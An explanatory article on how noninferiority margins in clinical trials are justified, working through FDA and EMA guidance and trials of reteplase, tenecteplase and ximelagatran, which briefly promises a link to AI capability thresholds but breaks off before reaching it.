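# Justifying Noninferiority and Safety Margins in Clinical Trials, and What This Means for AI Capability Thresholds

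## What a noninferiority trial tests and what the rules ask of its margin

A noninferiority trial is meant to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a stated amount, called the margin. Researchers set the margin before the trial begins, and their choice can decide the outcome, because the same result can succeed under a margin of 10 percentage points and fail under a margin of 5. Regulators have approved heart attack drugs, antibiotics and cancer drugs based on such trials. They also use trials of this form to test whether a drug adds more than a stated amount of risk, called the safety margin. In both cases, someone has to justify the margin. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty with capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which they require stronger safeguards.

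### Placebo, active control and the test

The most direct way to find out whether a drug works is a placebo-controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a placebo, which looks identical but contains no drug. The placebo cancels out the effect of believing that one has taken a medicine. It also cancels out natural recovery, other treatments and the effect of being in a trial, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), its edition of an international guideline. Both groups share these influences, so a difference between them comes from the drug or from chance.

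To allow for chance, statisticians put a 95% confidence interval around the observed difference. If the trial were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true difference. If the whole interval for drug minus placebo lies above zero, regulators conclude that the drug works.

A placebo can be hard to justify once an effective drug exists. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), the FDA's main guidance on these trials, repeats the rule from E10 that researchers should generally not give a placebo to patients who could receive an existing treatment that prevents death or irreversible harm. The rule has an exception for standard treatments so toxic that many patients have refused them. If going without treatment would cause only discomfort, a placebo is usually still acceptable, as long as patients know their alternatives and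 nobody pressures them.

For a heart attack or a serious infection, then, researchers compare the new drug with an active control, the existing and effective treatment. Write C for the effect of the active control, T for the effect of the new drug (larger is better) and M for the margin. The trial sets two hypotheses against each other:

H0: C − T ≥ M (the new drug is worse by M or more)

Ha: C − T < M (the new drug is worse by less than M, or no worse at all)

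The trial starts from the null hypothesis, H0, that the new drug is unacceptably worse, and rejects it only if the data provide enough evidence against it. Researchers compute the two-sided 95% confidence interval for C − T. Its upper bound is roughly the largest loss consistent with the data. If that bound is below M, they reject H0 and declare the new drug noninferior. Because only the upper bound matters, a drug whose true loss is exactly M has a 2.5% chance of being declared noninferior.

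Whether a trial shows noninferiority depends on the upper bound of the confidence interval for C − T, not just on the best single estimate. In one FDA example with a margin of 2 units, the drugs look equally effective, with an estimated difference of zero, but the trial fails because it is too imprecise to put the upper bound below 2. In another, the estimate favours the active control by 1 unit, and the whole interval lies between zero and the margin. The new drug is then noninferior and, by the ordinary statistical test, also inferior. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains this apparent contradiction by noting that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior". The term is a poor one because the trial shows a limit on how much worse the new drug could be, which doesn't rule out its being somewhat worse.

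A noninferiority margin has to be above zero because no trial can exclude every possible loss. Even if two drugs are truly equal, a larger trial only brings the upper bound on the loss closer to zero, and reaching zero would take an infinitely large trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) concludes that if no possible inferiority is acceptable, companies cannot use these trials to develop a drug that is merely as good as an old one.

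### How large the margin may be

The largest sensible margin is the active control's whole effect over placebo in the new trial, which the FDA calls M1. If the new drug is worse than the control by less than M1, it is still better than placebo. A trial without a placebo group can't measure M1, so researchers have to infer it from older placebo-controlled trials. The next section shows every step of this inference for clot-dissolving drugs.

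Showing that the new drug is slightly better than placebo is rarely enough, though. The trial has no placebo arm because the old drug gives patients an important benefit, and for the same reason it would be odd to approve a replacement that loses most of that benefit. Regulators therefore usually ask for a smaller margin, M2, which is the largest loss of the old drug's effect that they judge clinically acceptable. M2 can never be larger than M1, even if the old drug's effect is so small that doctors would accept losing all of it, because a trial with a margin above M1 could not show that the new drug has any effect.

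In an FDA example, at least 40% of patients recover on the active control and 30% on placebo, so M1 is 10 percentage points. If doctors want the new drug to keep at least half of that effect, M2 is 5 points, and the upper bound for C − T must be below 5 points. Halving the margin quadruples the number of patients needed, because sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin. By the standard formula, if 40% of patients recover on each drug, a trial needs about 500 patients per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a 10-point loss, and about 2,000 per group for the same chance of ruling out a 5-point loss.

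Now suppose that the control's true effect in the new trial was 8 points, perhaps because some patients had illnesses that neither drug could treat. The trial excludes a loss of 5 points, as planned, so the new drug is more than 8 − 5 = 3 points better than placebo and therefore works. But 3 points is only 37.5% of the control's effect, so the trial hasn't shown that the drug keeps half of it. To show that, the trial would have had to exclude a loss of 4 points. If a company had used the full 10 points as its margin, a drug 9 points worse than the control could pass despite being 1 point worse than placebo.

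The same subtraction gives the other cases:

| True effect of the active control in the new trial | New drug against placebo if the trial excludes a 5-point loss | New drug against placebo if the trial excludes a 10-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | more than 5 points better | better |
| 8 points | more than 3 points better | could be nearly 2 points worse |
| 5 points | better | could be nearly 5 points worse |
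| 0 points | could be nearly 5 points worse | could be nearly 10 points worse |

Setting M2 at 5 rather than 10 therefore also protects against overestimating M1, a purpose that has little to do with clinical judgment. The margin stays within the control's actual effect unless that effect is less than half of what was assumed.

### What the trial has to take on trust

The bottom row of the table shows the case that worries regulators most. Suppose neither drug has any effect in this particular trial, and 30% of patients recover in each group. With 2,000 patients per group, the interval for C − T runs from about −3 to +3 points, well inside the 5-point margin. The new drug passes, and a placebo would have passed too. Nothing in the trial distinguishes two ineffective drugs from two equally effective ones.

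Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to show a difference between treatments if one exists. In a noninferiority trial, the FDA takes this to mean that the active control would have beaten a placebo by at least M1 if the trial had included a placebo group. A trial that finds one drug better than another proves its assay sensitivity by doing so. A successful noninferiority trial usually doesn't prove it, so researchers have to argue for it from the record of earlier trials and how the new one was conducted.

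For some illnesses, past trial results are too inconsistent to support a noninferiority margin. Well-run trials of antidepressants often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, and E10 lists similar conditions, including anxiety, dementia, angina and seasonal allergies. Although nobody doubts that standard drugs for these conditions work, researchers can't specify a minimum effect that the drugs will have in the next trial, so they have no M1.

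Poor trial conduct can also destroy assay sensitivity. Schumi and Wittes describe an extreme case in which botched randomisation leaves half the patients in each group on the new drug and half on the old. A trial meant to show that the new drug is better would find no difference and fail, as it should, but a trial meant to show noninferiority would very probably succeed. Patients who skip doses, drop out or take other effective medicines also make the groups look more alike. Carelessness hurts the sponsor in most trials, but it can help the sponsor of a noninferiority trial. The FDA adds that statisticians usually cannot repair the damage afterwards.

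Even a flawless noninferiority trial relies on the constancy assumption, which is that the active control works as well now as it did in the old placebo-controlled trials. The assumption can fail when standard treatment changes. ACE inhibitors, a class of heart drugs, reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to diuretics and digoxin. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA says it does not know whether ACE inhibitors would still have the same effect alongside these drugs.

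It is not obvious whether a drug's relative or absolute effect should stay constant. Suppose that 10% of patients on placebo and 5% on the drug have a heart attack in one trial, and 6% and 3% in a later one. The drug halves the risk both times, so its relative effect is unchanged, but its absolute effect falls from 5 percentage points to 3. A margin of 4 points would have been small enough to prove an effect in the first trial, but in the second it would be larger than the drug's entire effect.

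In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the EMA expects companies to compare the new trial's patients, dropouts, missing data and active control results with those of the older trials. A mismatch would count against the margin, while a match is reassuring but proves little, because the control's effect is its difference from placebo, which a trial without a placebo group can't measure. The FDA calls this part of the uncertainty "largely unquantifiable". Only a trial that includes the new drug, the active control and placebo removes it, but the objection to placebo that led researchers to choose a noninferiority design often rules out such a trial.

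### The rules, from 1985 to the draft of 2025

Since 1985, the US federal regulation on adequate and well-controlled drug studies, 21 CFR 314.126, has stated that similarity between two drugs can mean "either that both drugs were effective or that neither was effective". A company that relies on similarity should assess whether its trial could have detected a difference and explain why the drugs should count as effective, for instance by citing earlier placebo-controlled trials. The regulation doesn't give a formula or a margin. Everything the FDA has published on margins since then is guidance, which doesn't bind companies or the agency.

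The margin appears in two guidelines of the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agree on common technical standards. The first is E9, on statistics, which the FDA published in *International Conference on Harmonisation; Guidance on Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials; Availability* (1998). E9 defines the margin as "the largest difference that can be judged as being clinically acceptable". The margin should also be smaller than the differences that the active control showed in its own superiority trials, and its choice "should be justified clinically". E9 also bars companies from declaring two drugs equivalent just because an ordinary test found no significant difference between them. This rule is right because a small enough trial will find no significant difference between almost any two drugs.

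The better-known wording comes from E10, which the ICH endorsed in July 2000. It states that setting the margin "is based on both statistical reasoning and clinical judgment", and that the result should reflect the uncertainties in the evidence and be "suitably conservative". The mention of statistical reasoning is new, since E9's section on noninferiority calls only for a clinical justification. Under E10, the margin also cannot exceed the smallest effect that the active control would reliably have over placebo in the planned trial. The ICH gave no instructions for calculating that effect and remarked that there was little published experience to go on.

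The European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued a guideline in July 2005 that took effect in January 2006. The EMA called for every margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and recommended three-group trials wherever possible. Companies could not define the margin as a proportion of the active control's effect over placebo. They also could not justify a wider margin by arguing that a tighter one would need too many patients: "A small study is not a justification for a wider non-inferiority margin."

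The EMA's case against setting the margin as a proportion of the old drug's effect is strongest when that effect is large. If an infection clears up in 15% of patients without treatment and in 75% with an antibiotic, the antibiotic's effect is 60 percentage points. A margin of half that effect, or 30 points, would let a new antibiotic cure as few as 45% of patients, which doctors would not accept.

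The FDA took the opposite approach. Its draft guidance of March 2010 introduced the labels M1 and M2, and in many heart trials M2 is half of M1. In its *Comments on Draft FDA "Guidance for Industry"*, the European Federation of Statisticians in the Pharmaceutical Industry objected that the FDA would hold drugs to different standards of efficacy depending on the type of trial. It wanted every drug to meet the same standard, being better than placebo, whether this was shown directly or through an active control. On that view, M1 would be enough. Companies also called M2 vague and subjective, and according to *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, in the trade publication Citeline, the FDA gave no new definition when it finished the document.

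The FDA issued the final version in November 2016 (*Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, 2016). In it, the agency answered a related objection, that M2 amounts to a test of comparative effectiveness that Congress never wrote into the drug law. It cited a 1995 policy statement by President Clinton and Vice President Gore, under which a new drug must be as effective as approved ones if the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is seriously contagious. This answer is reasonable for heart attacks but weaker for milder diseases, and it doesn't help in choosing between 40%, 50% and 60%.

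The FDA also corrected a statistical slip in the draft, which had suggested that the lower bound of the old trials' confidence interval is a lower limit on the control's actual effect in the new trial. It is a lower limit only on the control's true average effect. The effect realised in any single trial also varies by chance, and an interval that covered this variation would be much wider. The FDA kept the narrower interval, reasoning that the new trial's own confidence interval already allows for this variation.

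The FDA is stricter about M1 than M2. It treats a failure to exclude M1 like a failed placebo-controlled trial, but it might accept a trial showing that the new drug keeps 48% of the old drug's effect when the plan called for 50%. The FDA acknowledges that 50% is the usual figure "at least partly" because showing that a drug keeps 60% or more would take impractically large trials, a consideration the EMA had excluded in 2005. The agencies differ less on antibiotics, where the FDA commonly accepts margins of 10 to 15 points instead of taking half of a large effect. They do disagree about heart drugs, and the same disagreement reappears in cancer trials, where companies and regulators argued over how much loss of effect is acceptable.

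In November 2025 the EMA proposed a replacement for its 2005 guideline that separates two aims the older texts had combined. Under the draft, a company that wants only to show that its drug beats placebo may define the margin by the fraction of the old drug's effect to be kept, as a safeguard in case the constancy assumption is somewhat wrong. This gives an official purpose to the cushion between 5 and 10 points in the FDA's example. A company that wants to show that its drug is not unacceptably worse than the old one can't rely on a fraction alone and has to explain what the loss of effect would mean for patients.

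The EMA is still strict about feasibility. Under its draft, companies should say so if no trial of realistic size could exclude an important loss, since "it is not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin". The EMA is also stricter than the FDA about trade-offs. The FDA allows a wider M2 for a drug with an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. Under the EMA draft, a company cannot widen the margin in advance because it expects such advantages, though regulators may consider them once the trial has demonstrated them.

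Consultation on the draft closed on 31 May 2026. In August 2026 the agency's page for it, *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), still listed it as a draft, so the 2005 guideline remained in place.

The American and European texts also differ in scope. The FDA's 2016 guidance makes no recommendations on noninferiority designs for evaluating a drug's safety. The EMA draft covers safety trials that compare a drug with an active control, a placebo or no treatment to show that the drug does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. E10's warning about assay sensitivity applies fully to these trials, because finding no added risk is little evidence of safety unless the trial could have detected such a risk.

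The draft says little about the size of a safety margin, except that it should have a clinical justification, "e.g., an acceptable increase in risk". The EMA had already cautioned in 2005 that much of its reasoning about efficacy would not apply to safety, above all the part about proving an effect over placebo. M1 comes from that part. It is the ceiling on an efficacy margin, beyond which the new drug might have no effect, and researchers can estimate it from old trials. Researchers can't learn from old trials how many extra heart attacks would make a diabetes drug unacceptable, so the FDA had to set its limit on that risk another way.

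## Clot-dissolving drugs and a margin taken from old placebo trials

For heart attack drugs, the FDA did have old trials to learn from. Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle, and thrombolytic drugs dissolve the clot. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown in large placebo-controlled trials that the thrombolytic streptokinase prevents deaths. Withholding it became hard to defend, so companies had to compare newer thrombolytics with older ones.

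Reteplase, one of the newer drugs, was appealing partly because it was convenient. Doctors inject it twice, 30 minutes apart, while streptokinase has to be infused into a vein for an hour. That convenience might be worth a very small loss of effect, and the FDA had to decide how large a loss to accept.

### From 2.6 points to 1.05

The FDA started by pooling all the available placebo-controlled trials of streptokinase. *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither* (1988) reports one such trial, ISIS-2, which enrolled 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. Of the patients assigned to streptokinase, 9.2% died of vascular causes within five weeks. The FDA generally wants every relevant trial in the pool, because leaving out a trial that found no effect would make the old drug look more effective than it is and make M1 too large.

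In the pooled trials, streptokinase lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points. The FDA set M1 at 2.1 points, the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval. If it had used 2.6, the drug's true effect would have been about as likely to fall short of M1 as to exceed it.

The FDA then decided on clinical grounds that a trial of any new thrombolytic should rule out a loss of more than half of streptokinase's benefit. It set M2 at 1.05 points, half of the cautious estimate of 2.1. The margin is stricter than it sounds because the FDA halved the cautious estimate and not the average. If streptokinase really saves 2.6 points, a drug that is 1.05 points worse still saves 1.55, or about 60% of the effect.

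This is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method. The first 95% refers to the confidence interval from the old trials and the second to the interval from the new one. Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, credits the method to the FDA's centre for biological products. He explains that using the lower bound allows for both chance in the old trials and doubts about the constancy assumption. But a confidence interval accounts only for chance, so the lower bound may not be low enough to cover those doubts.

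The company tested reteplase in INJECT, a trial of 6,010 patients at 208 centres in nine countries, described in Wilcox (1995), *Randomised, double-blind comparison of reteplase double-bolus administration with streptokinase*. The trial required a death rate no more than 1 percentage point above streptokinase's, slightly stricter than the FDA's margin of 1.05. After 35 days, 9.02% of the reteplase patients and 9.53% of the streptokinase patients had died. The difference was 0.51 points in favour of reteplase, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.74 points better to 0.73 points worse, according to BestBETs' review for emergency doctors, *Reteplase versus streptokinase for thrombolysis of acute ST elevation myocardial infarction*. Since 0.73 is less than 1.05, reteplase met the FDA's margin, and the FDA approved it.

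The FDA used a one-sided 95% bound, which equals the upper end of a two-sided 90% interval. A drug exactly 1.05 points worse than streptokinase would therefore have had a 5% chance of passing, twice the usual 2.5%. This did not change the result, because the usual two-sided 95% interval would have ended at about 0.96 points, below the 1.05-point margin.

Reteplase can still beat placebo if the constancy assumption fails, as long as streptokinase lowered the death rate in INJECT by more than 0.73 percentage points, the upper bound on the loss from using reteplase instead. That is about a third of M1. The death rate on streptokinase was also close to the 9.2% in ISIS-2, but this is weak reassurance, because similar death rates in different patients don't imply that the drug saved the same number of them. ISIS-2 admitted patients with a suspected heart attack up to 24 hours after it began, while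 INJECT required signs of one on an electrocardiogram.

### What the margin costs in patients

INJECT had about 3,000 patients per group, which is few for a margin of 1.05 points. The standard formula for the number needed in each group is:

n = (zα + zβ)² × [pC(1 − pC) + pT(1 − pT)] ÷ (M − d)²

Here pC and pT are the expected death rates on the active control and the new drug, M is the margin, and d is how much worse the new drug truly is (zero if the drugs are equal). The two z values set the error rates. For a 2.5% chance of passing a drug that is worse by exactly the margin, zα is 1.96, and for a 90% chance of passing a drug that is just as good, zβ is 1.28. With a 9% death rate on both drugs and a margin of 1.05 points:

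n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × (2 × 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.0105² ≈ 15,600

That makes about 31,200 patients, five times as many as INJECT had. If reteplase and streptokinase had been equally effective, a trial of INJECT's size would have had only about a 40% chance of passing, even with the one-sided 95% bound. INJECT passed because the reteplase patients did half a percentage point better, whether through a real advantage or luck.

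The formula squares the margin, which is why halving it quadruples the trial. For the same 9% death rate and the same error rates, the choice of M2 has these consequences:

| Share of M1 that the new drug must keep | Margin | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 points | 3,900 |
| 50% | 1.05 points | 15,600 |
| 60% | 0.84 points | 24,400 |
| 75% | 0.525 points | 62,400 |

A sponsor who wanted to show that reteplase keeps three quarters of M1 would have needed about 125,000 heart attack patients. The table helps explain why the FDA so often requires keeping only half. A more generous estimate of M1 would also allow a smaller trial. If the FDA had halved the average of 2.6 points instead of the lower bound, the margin would have been 1.3 points, and the trial would have needed about 10,200 patients per group.

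### When fewer patients die

A weakness in the margin of 1.05 points was already visible in the old trials. The death rate in the placebo groups fell over the years researchers ran them. If streptokinase prevents a constant proportion of deaths, its absolute effect shrinks along with the death rate, and an M1 of 2.1 points gradually becomes too large.

The FDA illustrates the problem with four hypothetical studies in which the drug always cuts the rate of treatment failure by a quarter. The last column is the difference between the two rates:

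| Study | Failure rate on the active control | Failure rate on placebo | Ratio | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 3/4 | 5 points |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 3/4 | 10 points |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 3/4 | 15 points |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 3/4 | 20 points |

Suppose a company takes its M1 of 20 points from Study 4 and then runs a noninferiority trial in patients like those in Study 1. The active control fails in 15% of them. A new drug that fails in 34% would be within the margin, although a placebo would have failed in only 20%. A margin set as a ratio avoids this. The inverse of 3/4 is 1.33, and 15% multiplied by 1.33 is 20%, the placebo rate, so the margin shrinks to 5 points.

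Cutting deaths by a quarter is also realistic for thrombolytics. *An international randomized trial*, the paper on the large GUSTO-I trial, reports that the earlier large trials together found a 25% reduction in deaths. A drug with that effect lowers mortality by 3 percentage points if 12% of untreated patients would die, but by only 1 point if 4% would, which is less than the 1.05-point margin.

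The FDA therefore switched to ratios for later thrombolytics, because the relative effect had looked more stable as care improved. The next case was tenecteplase, a modified form of alteplase that doctors can give as a single injection. The active control was alteplase infused over 90 minutes, which had done better than streptokinase in GUSTO-I.

The FDA's review of the old trials suggested that alteplase reduces the death rate to at most 0.78 of the rate on placebo. This figure is again the cautious end of a confidence interval, and it makes M1 a reduction of 0.22. Half of that is 0.11, so tenecteplase had to keep the death rate to no more than 0.89 of the placebo rate. But the new trial would compare tenecteplase with alteplase and not with placebo, so the FDA divided one ratio by the other:

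(tenecteplase ÷ placebo) ÷ (alteplase ÷ placebo) = 0.89 ÷ 0.78 = 1.14

If 100 out of 1,000 patients would die on placebo, then 78 would die on alteplase and at most 89 may die on tenecteplase, which is 14% more than on alteplase. This limit depends slightly on how the effect is halved. Fleming recommends halving it on a logarithmic scale, since statisticians analyse ratios as logarithms, and this would have given a slightly stricter limit of 1.13.

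*Single-bolus tenecteplase compared with front-loaded alteplase in acute myocardial infarction* (ASSENT-2 Investigators, 1999) reports a trial that randomly assigned 16,949 patients in 1,021 hospitals to one of the two drugs. The investigators set two limits on the increase in deaths with tenecteplase, 1 percentage point and a relative 14%, and the drug had to meet whichever proved smaller. They expected 7.2% of patients to die on alteplase, and 14% of that is almost exactly 1 point. With a one-sided error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of success, the formula above gives about 16,500 patients, which matches the figure in the paper.

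Fewer patients died than the investigators had expected. The 30-day death rates were 6.18% on tenecteplase and 6.15% on alteplase, which the investigators called the lowest in any large thrombolytic trial. A 14% increase over 6.15% is 0.86 percentage points, so the relative limit had become stricter than the absolute one. The ratio of the death rates was 1.004, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.914 to 1.104. The upper bound was below the limit of 1.14, and it would still have been below it, at about 1.12, with a two-sided 95% interval. The FDA approved tenecteplase.

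Tenecteplase was no better than alteplase at preventing deaths, but it was quicker to inject, and fewer patients who received it needed a blood transfusion (4.25% against 5.49%). There is little reason to suspect that carelessness in running the trial made the drugs look alike, since more than 96% of patients in each group received close to the planned dose and the investigators knew whether all but six patients were alive at 30 days. For those six, they assumed death rates of 8.2% on tenecteplase and 7.2% on alteplase, which counted against the new drug.

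Using a ratio still requires the constancy assumption. About 81% of the ASSENT-2 patients took beta blockers, just over half took ACE inhibitors and nearly a third took statins. Alteplase's ratio stays at 0.78 only if alteplase still prevents the same proportion of the deaths that would otherwise occur among patients on these drugs. If beta blockers now save some of the patients whom alteplase would have saved, the ratio moves towards 1. But tenecteplase would still beat placebo even if alteplase cut deaths by only 10%, less than half of the 22% that the FDA assumed.

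Sponsors have a reason to dislike margins set as ratios, though. If the death rate halves, a trial with a fixed 1-point margin needs about half as many patients, because rarer deaths vary less by chance, while a trial with a relative margin of 14% needs about twice as many. An absolute margin therefore makes trials cheaper as death rates fall, even though the margin becomes harder to defend.

### Tenecteplase for strokes

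In early 2025 the FDA approved tenecteplase for ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The standard drug was again alteplase, which takes an hour to infuse for a stroke, while tenecteplase takes about five seconds to inject. The evidence came from a Canadian noninferiority trial, which Menon, Buck and colleagues (2022) reported in *Intravenous tenecteplase compared with alteplase for acute ischaemic stroke in Canada (AcT)*.

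The main outcome in AcT was good recovery rather than death. Three to four months after the stroke, interviewers who did not know which drug a patient had received scored the patient's disability on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). A score of 0 or 1, meaning no significant disability, counted as a good recovery. The margin was 5 percentage points, so the trial had to show that tenecteplase would reduce the number of good recoveries by fewer than 5 per 100 patients.

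Menon and colleagues gave two reasons for the 5 points. The margin preserves at least half of the average effect of alteplase in the old trials, and it lies below the lower confidence bound of that effect, which is about 6 points. In the FDA's terms, M1 was about 6 and M2 was 5. This rule is looser than the one for reteplase, because the investigators took half of the average and only checked the result against the lower bound. Half of the lower bound would have been about 3 points. Both reasons concern alteplase's effect over placebo, not how many extra disabled patients would be acceptable in exchange for a faster injection.

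Among patients with a recorded outcome, 36.9% of those on tenecteplase and 34.8% of those on alteplase recovered well. The difference was 2.1 points in favour of tenecteplase, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 points worse to 6.9 points better. Tenecteplase would also have passed with a margin of 3 points, so the looser margin didn't change the trial's overall result.

AcT enrolled only 1,600 patients because the investigators assumed tenecteplase would be better, with 38% of patients recovering well against 35% on alteplase. That makes d minus 3 points in the formula, so M − d is 8 points instead of 5. If they had assumed the drugs were equally good, they would have needed about 4,000 patients, allowing for the same dropout. With the patients they had, tenecteplase would have had only a slightly better than even chance of passing if it were exactly as good as alteplase. This kind of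 optimism makes a good drug more likely to fail, without making it easier for a bad one to pass.

The approval is based on a smaller group. AcT included patients up to 4.5 hours after their first symptoms, but the US label, as reproduced in Guideline Central's *tenecteplase (TNKase) Drug Information*, specifies treatment within 3 hours and describes the 1,147 patients treated that early. In this group tenecteplase did 0.7 points better than alteplase, with an interval from 4.9 points worse to 6.3 better, according to epocrates' *TNKase approved for acute ischemic stroke* (2025). The lower end of that interval meets a 5-point margin by 0.1 points but would fail a 3-point margin. If alteplase's effect in these patients was 6 points, tenecteplase would be only about 1 point better than placebo in the worst case. But thrombolytics generally work better the earlier patients get them, so alteplase's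 effect in this group was probably larger than 6 points, which would also raise tenecteplase's worst-case advantage over placebo.

Other stroke trials of the same two drugs used quite different margins. *Tenecteplase versus alteplase for thrombolysis in patients*, which reports the TASTE trial, uses a margin of 3 percentage points. The planned sample was only 832 patients, which was enough because the investigators expected tenecteplase to do 8 points better. *Tenecteplase Versus Alteplase in Acute Ischemic Stroke in Chinese Patients*, the protocol of the ORIGINAL trial, uses a ratio and requires the rate of good recovery on tenecteplase to be more than 0.937 times the rate on alteplase. If 35% of patients recover well on alteplase, that allows a loss of about 2.2 points. AcT would have narrowly missed this standard, since the lower bound of its ratio works out to about 0.93.

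The widest range of margins comes from a 2019 analysis by Burgos and Saver. The review *Tenecteplase or Alteplase* reports that they combined five trials and tested the result against margins of 6.5, 5 and 1.3 points. Tenecteplase met all three, but critics objected that the main margin of 6.5 points came from a trial comparing two doses of alteplase. The objection is reasonable, because a difference between two doses is weak evidence of how much better alteplase is than no treatment. The 6.5 points also exceed the 6 that Menon and colleagues took as the lower bound of alteplase's effect, so a drug could meet that margin without being any better than placebo. A single trial with a 1.3-point margin would need about 28,000 patients per group if the drugs were equally effective, compared with about 1,900 for a 5-point margin.

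## Ximelagatran and capecitabine, two ways to combine old and new trials

For reteplase and tenecteplase, the FDA took a margin from the old trials and then tested the new trial against it. The synthesis method instead combines the old and new results in one calculation that tests whether the new drug keeps a required fraction of the active control's effect. A drug that passes by a fixed margin also passes by synthesis if the required fraction is the same, so the choice of method could not have changed the outcome for the clot-dissolving drugs. The choice matters for drugs with weaker results. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA works through two of them: the anticoagulant ximelagatran, which it had rejected, and the cancer drug capecitabine, which it had approved.

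### Warfarin's effect as a ratio

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Warfarin prevents most of these strokes, but doctors have to keep testing the patient's blood and adjusting the dose, because too little warfarin allows clots and too much causes bleeding. AstraZeneca developed ximelagatran as a replacement that patients could take at a fixed dose without this monitoring.

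*SPORTIF V*, which *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* describes, was a double-blind trial of 3,922 patients at 409 North American sites. It counted strokes and clots that blocked arteries elsewhere in the body. Six older trials, published between 1989 and 1993, had compared warfarin with placebo. The last column below is the difference between the two event rates the FDA lists:

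| Trial | Events per year on warfarin | Events per year on placebo | Ratio (95% interval) | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFASAK | 2.18% | 5.28% | 0.41 (0.19 to 0.89) | 3.1 points |
| BAATAF | 0.62% | 2.99% | 0.21 (0.06 to 0.72) | 2.4 points |
| EAFT | 4.14% | 13.3% | 0.31 (0.19 to 0.51) | 9.2 points |
| CAFA | 2.95% | 4.56% | 0.65 (0.26 to 1.64) | 1.6 points |
| SPAF I | 3.08% | 8.20% | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.84) | 5.1 points |
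| SPINAF | 1.84% | 4.97% | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.79) | 3.1 points |

The absolute effects vary almost sixfold, while five of the six ratios lie between 0.21 and 0.41. EAFT enrolled only patients who had recently had a stroke or a brief warning attack, so its placebo patients had far more events than those in the other trials, but warfarin prevented about the same proportion of events. The exception is CAFA, which recorded only 18 events and which its investigators stopped early because AFASAK and SPAF I had already favoured warfarin.

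The FDA pooled the six trials with a method that allows the true effect to differ between them. Patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many events as patients on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.248 to 0.527. M1 comes from the cautious end of that interval, where patients on placebo have 1 ÷ 0.527 = 1.898 times the risk of patients on warfarin.

The FDA wanted ximelagatran to keep at least half of warfarin's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. Ratios combine by multiplication, so ordinary distances between them are misleading. Doubling a risk and then halving it leaves it unchanged, yet 2 is farther from 1 than 0.5 is. On the log scale, both are 0.693 from zero, in opposite directions. The logarithm of 1.898 is 0.641, half of that is 0.320, and converting back gives M2 = 1.378. This is the square root of 1.898, so two successive losses of 1.378 multiply to the whole effect.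 Halving the excess risk on the ordinary scale would have given a looser margin of 1.449.

In SPORTIF V the ratio of events on ximelagatran to events on warfarin was 1.39, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The upper bound is above both margins, and even the best estimate is slightly above M2. Multiplying the upper bound by 0.527, the cautious estimate from the old trials, gives 1.12, or 12% more events than on placebo.

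### AstraZeneca's margin of 2 points

AstraZeneca's *EXANTA® (ximelagatran) Tablets NDA 21-686 FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2004) nevertheless reported a success. The margin was an absolute 2 percentage points per year. The event rates were 1.6% on ximelagatran and 1.2% on warfarin, and the upper bound of the difference was 1.03 points, well below the margin.

*Testimony on Ximelagatran (Exanta)*, which the consumer group Public Citizen gave to the FDA's advisers, says the company had expected 3.1% of the warfarin patients to have an event each year. The margin of two percentage points therefore allowed 5.1% on ximelagatran, or 1.65 times the warfarin rate, which is already looser than 1.378. The actual warfarin rate was 1.16%, so the margin allowed 3.16%, or 2.7 times the warfarin rate. If warfarin cut the risk to 0.361 times the risk on placebo, placebo patients in SPORTIF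 V would have had an event rate of about 3.2% per year. A drug that did almost nothing could therefore have met the margin in a large enough trial.

With the cautious ratio of 0.527 and a warfarin rate of 1.16%, the same arithmetic gives warfarin a total effect of only 1.04 points per year, barely more than the upper bound of 1.03 points. A margin comparable to the FDA's M2 would have been half that effect, about 0.5 points. As with the thrombolytics, low event rates had made an absolute margin too large.

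In a draft review, *NDA 21-686 Ximelagatran (H376/95)*, the FDA's medical officer, Desai, called the margin "too liberal". The reviewing division had never formally agreed to it, and ximelagatran could have met it even if it were only half as effective as warfarin. The FDA's statistical reviewer, quoted by Public Citizen, concluded that AstraZeneca had not shown noninferiority unless doctors judged a loss of 2 points acceptable.

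AstraZeneca's second trial, SPORTIF III, had a similar design, except that patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug. Ximelagatran did better than warfarin in that trial, with a ratio of 0.71 and an interval from 0.48 to 1.06, which easily meets M2. Pooling the two trials in the standard way gives a ratio of about 0.97 with an upper bound of 1.30, which would also meet M2.

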